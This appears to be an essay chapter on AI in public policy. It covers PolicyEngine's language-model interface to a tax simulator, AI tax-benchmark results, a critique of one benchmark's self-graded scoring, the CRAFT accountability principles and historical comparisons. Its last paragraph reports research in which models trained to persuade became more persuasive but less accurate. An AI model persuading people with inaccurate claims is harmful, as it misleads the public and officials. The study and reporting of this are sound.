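### An AI that calls a simulator

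An official who needs a figure can avoid most of these problems by leaving the calculation to an ordinary policy model. PolicyEngine, a free tax and benefit simulator, encodes the rules for income tax, food assistance and many other programmes in published code. Two outside reviewers examined the software for the paper *policyengine* (Ahmadi, Ghenis and colleagues, 2026). The chapter *AI Enters the Picture* describes how PolicyEngine uses a language model to turn a question into settings, send them to the simulator and explain the results.

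Suppose a legislator asks what would happen if a child tax credit became fully refundable, which means that the government pays out whatever is left after the credit has reduced a family's tax to zero. In a simplified version, the credit is $2,000 per child and not refundable at all. A parent with two children owes $1,500 in tax:

credit used today = $1,500

credit after the reform = 2 × $2,000 = $4,000

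gain = $4,000 − $1,500 = $2,500

The language model sets "refundable" to "yes" and leaves every other rule unchanged. The simulator repeats the calculation for thousands of households in a survey. If this family represents 1,000 similar families, it adds 1,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 million to the cost. An analyst can inspect the setting, rerun the simulation and get the same total. The language model can still misread the question, for example by choosing the wrong year, but the analyst can see that error in the settings.

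Models that estimate taxes and benefits on their own make many more errors, though they are improving. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), leading models got fewer than a third of simplified American tax returns right. Columbia DAPLab gave 2026 models a different test of 55 invented cases covering 63 tax issues, and the best model completed 64 percent of the cases without an error. Access to official tax guidance helped. In tests by Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, Claude Fable 5 scored 63.4 percent on questions about food assistance, 67.7 percent with web search, and 71.7 percent when it could also continue the conversation.

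*PolicyBench v2* (Ghenis 2026) appears to strongly support giving AI models a policy simulator. Max Ghenis, one of the developers of the simulator PolicyEngine, asked models for 14 figures, such as federal income tax and food assistance, for each of 100 invented households. Working alone, four models came within 10 percent of the right answer in 62 to 72 percent of cases. In the runs with PolicyEngine, 100 percent of the answers were that close.

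But the test took PolicyEngine's own results as the correct answers. It also read the simulator's output directly, without checking what the language model told the user, and filled in the household's details if the model had left them out. These choices almost guaranteed a score of 100 percent. The score shows that the models could call the tool, but not that PolicyEngine had the tax law right. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* now tests only models working alone, and PolicyEngine describes its reference answers as "not administrative truth". This case supports the advice in Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* to ask what someone claims, what they tested and whether the two match.

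Mathematica's survey tasks are better evidence, because the company had validated the answers independently of the models. When the models had no access to the data, their errors were often large enough to change a decision. When they could write and run code, they got 75 to 92 percent of the descriptive tasks right, depending on the model. ChatGPT 5.1 got every causal task right, but other models did much worse. Badly labelled data made all the models less accurate.

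A simulator also does not answer some of the hardest questions. Analysts using PolicyEngine take estimates of how people will respond to a tax from economic research, not from its language model, and the model does not decide whether a reform is worth its cost. When PolicyEngine's developers tried to automate more of the research with several AI agents, the agents handled standard analyses well but struggled with how British benefits interact. They coded Universal Credit and Housing Benefit correctly one at a time but missed how the two reduce each other as a family's earnings rise, so someone who knew the system well still had to catch the error.

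### A person who answers for the result

When nobody can fully explain an answer, it becomes more important that somebody is responsible for using it. The CRAFT principles, which Fourie and colleagues published in July 2026, include this rule among five:

| Principle | What it asks of officials |
|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, choose the model and data deliberately, and keep the ability to do the work without it |
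| Rigour | Treat the output as unverified until someone has compared it with original sources and an expert has tested it |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision to which the model contributed |
| Fairness | Look for people and ideas that the model has left out or misrepresented, and find other sources on them |
| Transparency | State where and how the model was used, in more detail when it affected the substance |

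Fourie and colleagues argue that using a language model without saying so is not plagiarism, since there is no author to steal from. They want disclosure because people can accept a policy as legitimate only if they can find out how it came about. They think a model's use needs little disclosure if it only corrected grammar, but a lot if it chose the arguments. They applied this standard to their own paper, disclosing that a language model helped gather and combine sources and drafted the first version of the summary table.

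The principles are sensible, but rigour takes the most time. If a briefing contains 200 factual claims and each takes ten minutes to check, the official needs 33 hours, which may be more time than the model saved. The official could check a random 20 instead. If ten of the 200 claims are false, the chance of finding at least one is about two in three, so sampling is worth doing, but a single small sample is a weak basis for an important decision. The quotations in Turobov and Coyle's protocol make each check faster.

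Fourie and colleagues write that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place. Without them, a named official is just the person who gets the blame. Turobov and Coyle propose, more concretely, that each department's accountable officer approve the method before staff use it, with its drawbacks written down and a clear rule on whether staff may send documents outside the department. An officer can reasonably answer for that choice because it concerns procedures the officer can understand and change, but answering for the values inside a commercial model is much harder.

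### How different AI is from earlier models

In *AI in public policy*, Rory Weal says he thinks people exaggerate AI's novelty. He compares it with the survey of London poverty that the businessman Charles Booth began in the 1880s. Booth's team walked the city street by street and filled 17 volumes. The data were rich but prejudiced, and described the poorest class as "vicious, semi-criminal". A harsh government could have used them to justify cruel policies, but a reforming one drew on Booth's work when it introduced old-age pensions and free school meals. Weal concludes that AI is likewise only as good as its data and the purpose it serves, and that officials should treat it as one flawed tool among many.

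The history of policy models gives Weal a good deal of support. Modellers fed guesses into equations, readers mistook scenarios for forecasts, and politicians quoted the figure that suited them, all without any AI. Weal also cites automated systems in Michigan and the Netherlands that wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud. The faults he describes, such as bad data and decisions that nobody could challenge, would be just as harmful in a system that used no machine learning.

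Xiaochang Li takes the opposite view in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, in Issues in Science and Technology. She traces modern language models to speech recognition research at IBM in the 1970s, where researchers gave up describing the rules of language and used statistics to predict the next word. She argues that this method predicts the results of processes it cannot describe or explain, so more data will not fix its tendency to produce misinformation. Language models differ in this way from DICE and World3, which are at least built on a stated theory of how the world works. They differ less from the first IHME forecasts, which were only a curve fitted to deaths, though critics could see the curve and say why it was wrong.

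Private ownership is a partly new problem. Universities and private groups built World3, DICE and CovidSim, and some of them were slow to release their work. But they had little to lose by releasing it, whereas an AI company's weights are among its most valuable assets. Shearer and Davies note that many people in AI policy expect the largest firms' spending on computing power to give them a lasting advantage. If that happens, a government that distrusts one supplier may have few alternatives.

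This is more serious for language models because they can be used for many subjects and tasks, while a budget or epidemic model covers only one subject. The same language model can summarise the evidence for a ministry, write the opposition's reply and help the auditor who examines both. If it gets a study wrong, all three may repeat the mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Parliaments have relied on separate offices with separate staff to prevent such shared mistakes.

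Older models also could not respond to objections from an official who doubted their results, such as Nordhaus's carbon price. A chatbot can answer every objection fluently, and the official may find it harder to tell whether the answers are good. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* on conversations between 19 language models and almost 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its claims less accurate. The participants were members of the public, and a minister with expert staff may be harder to persuade.
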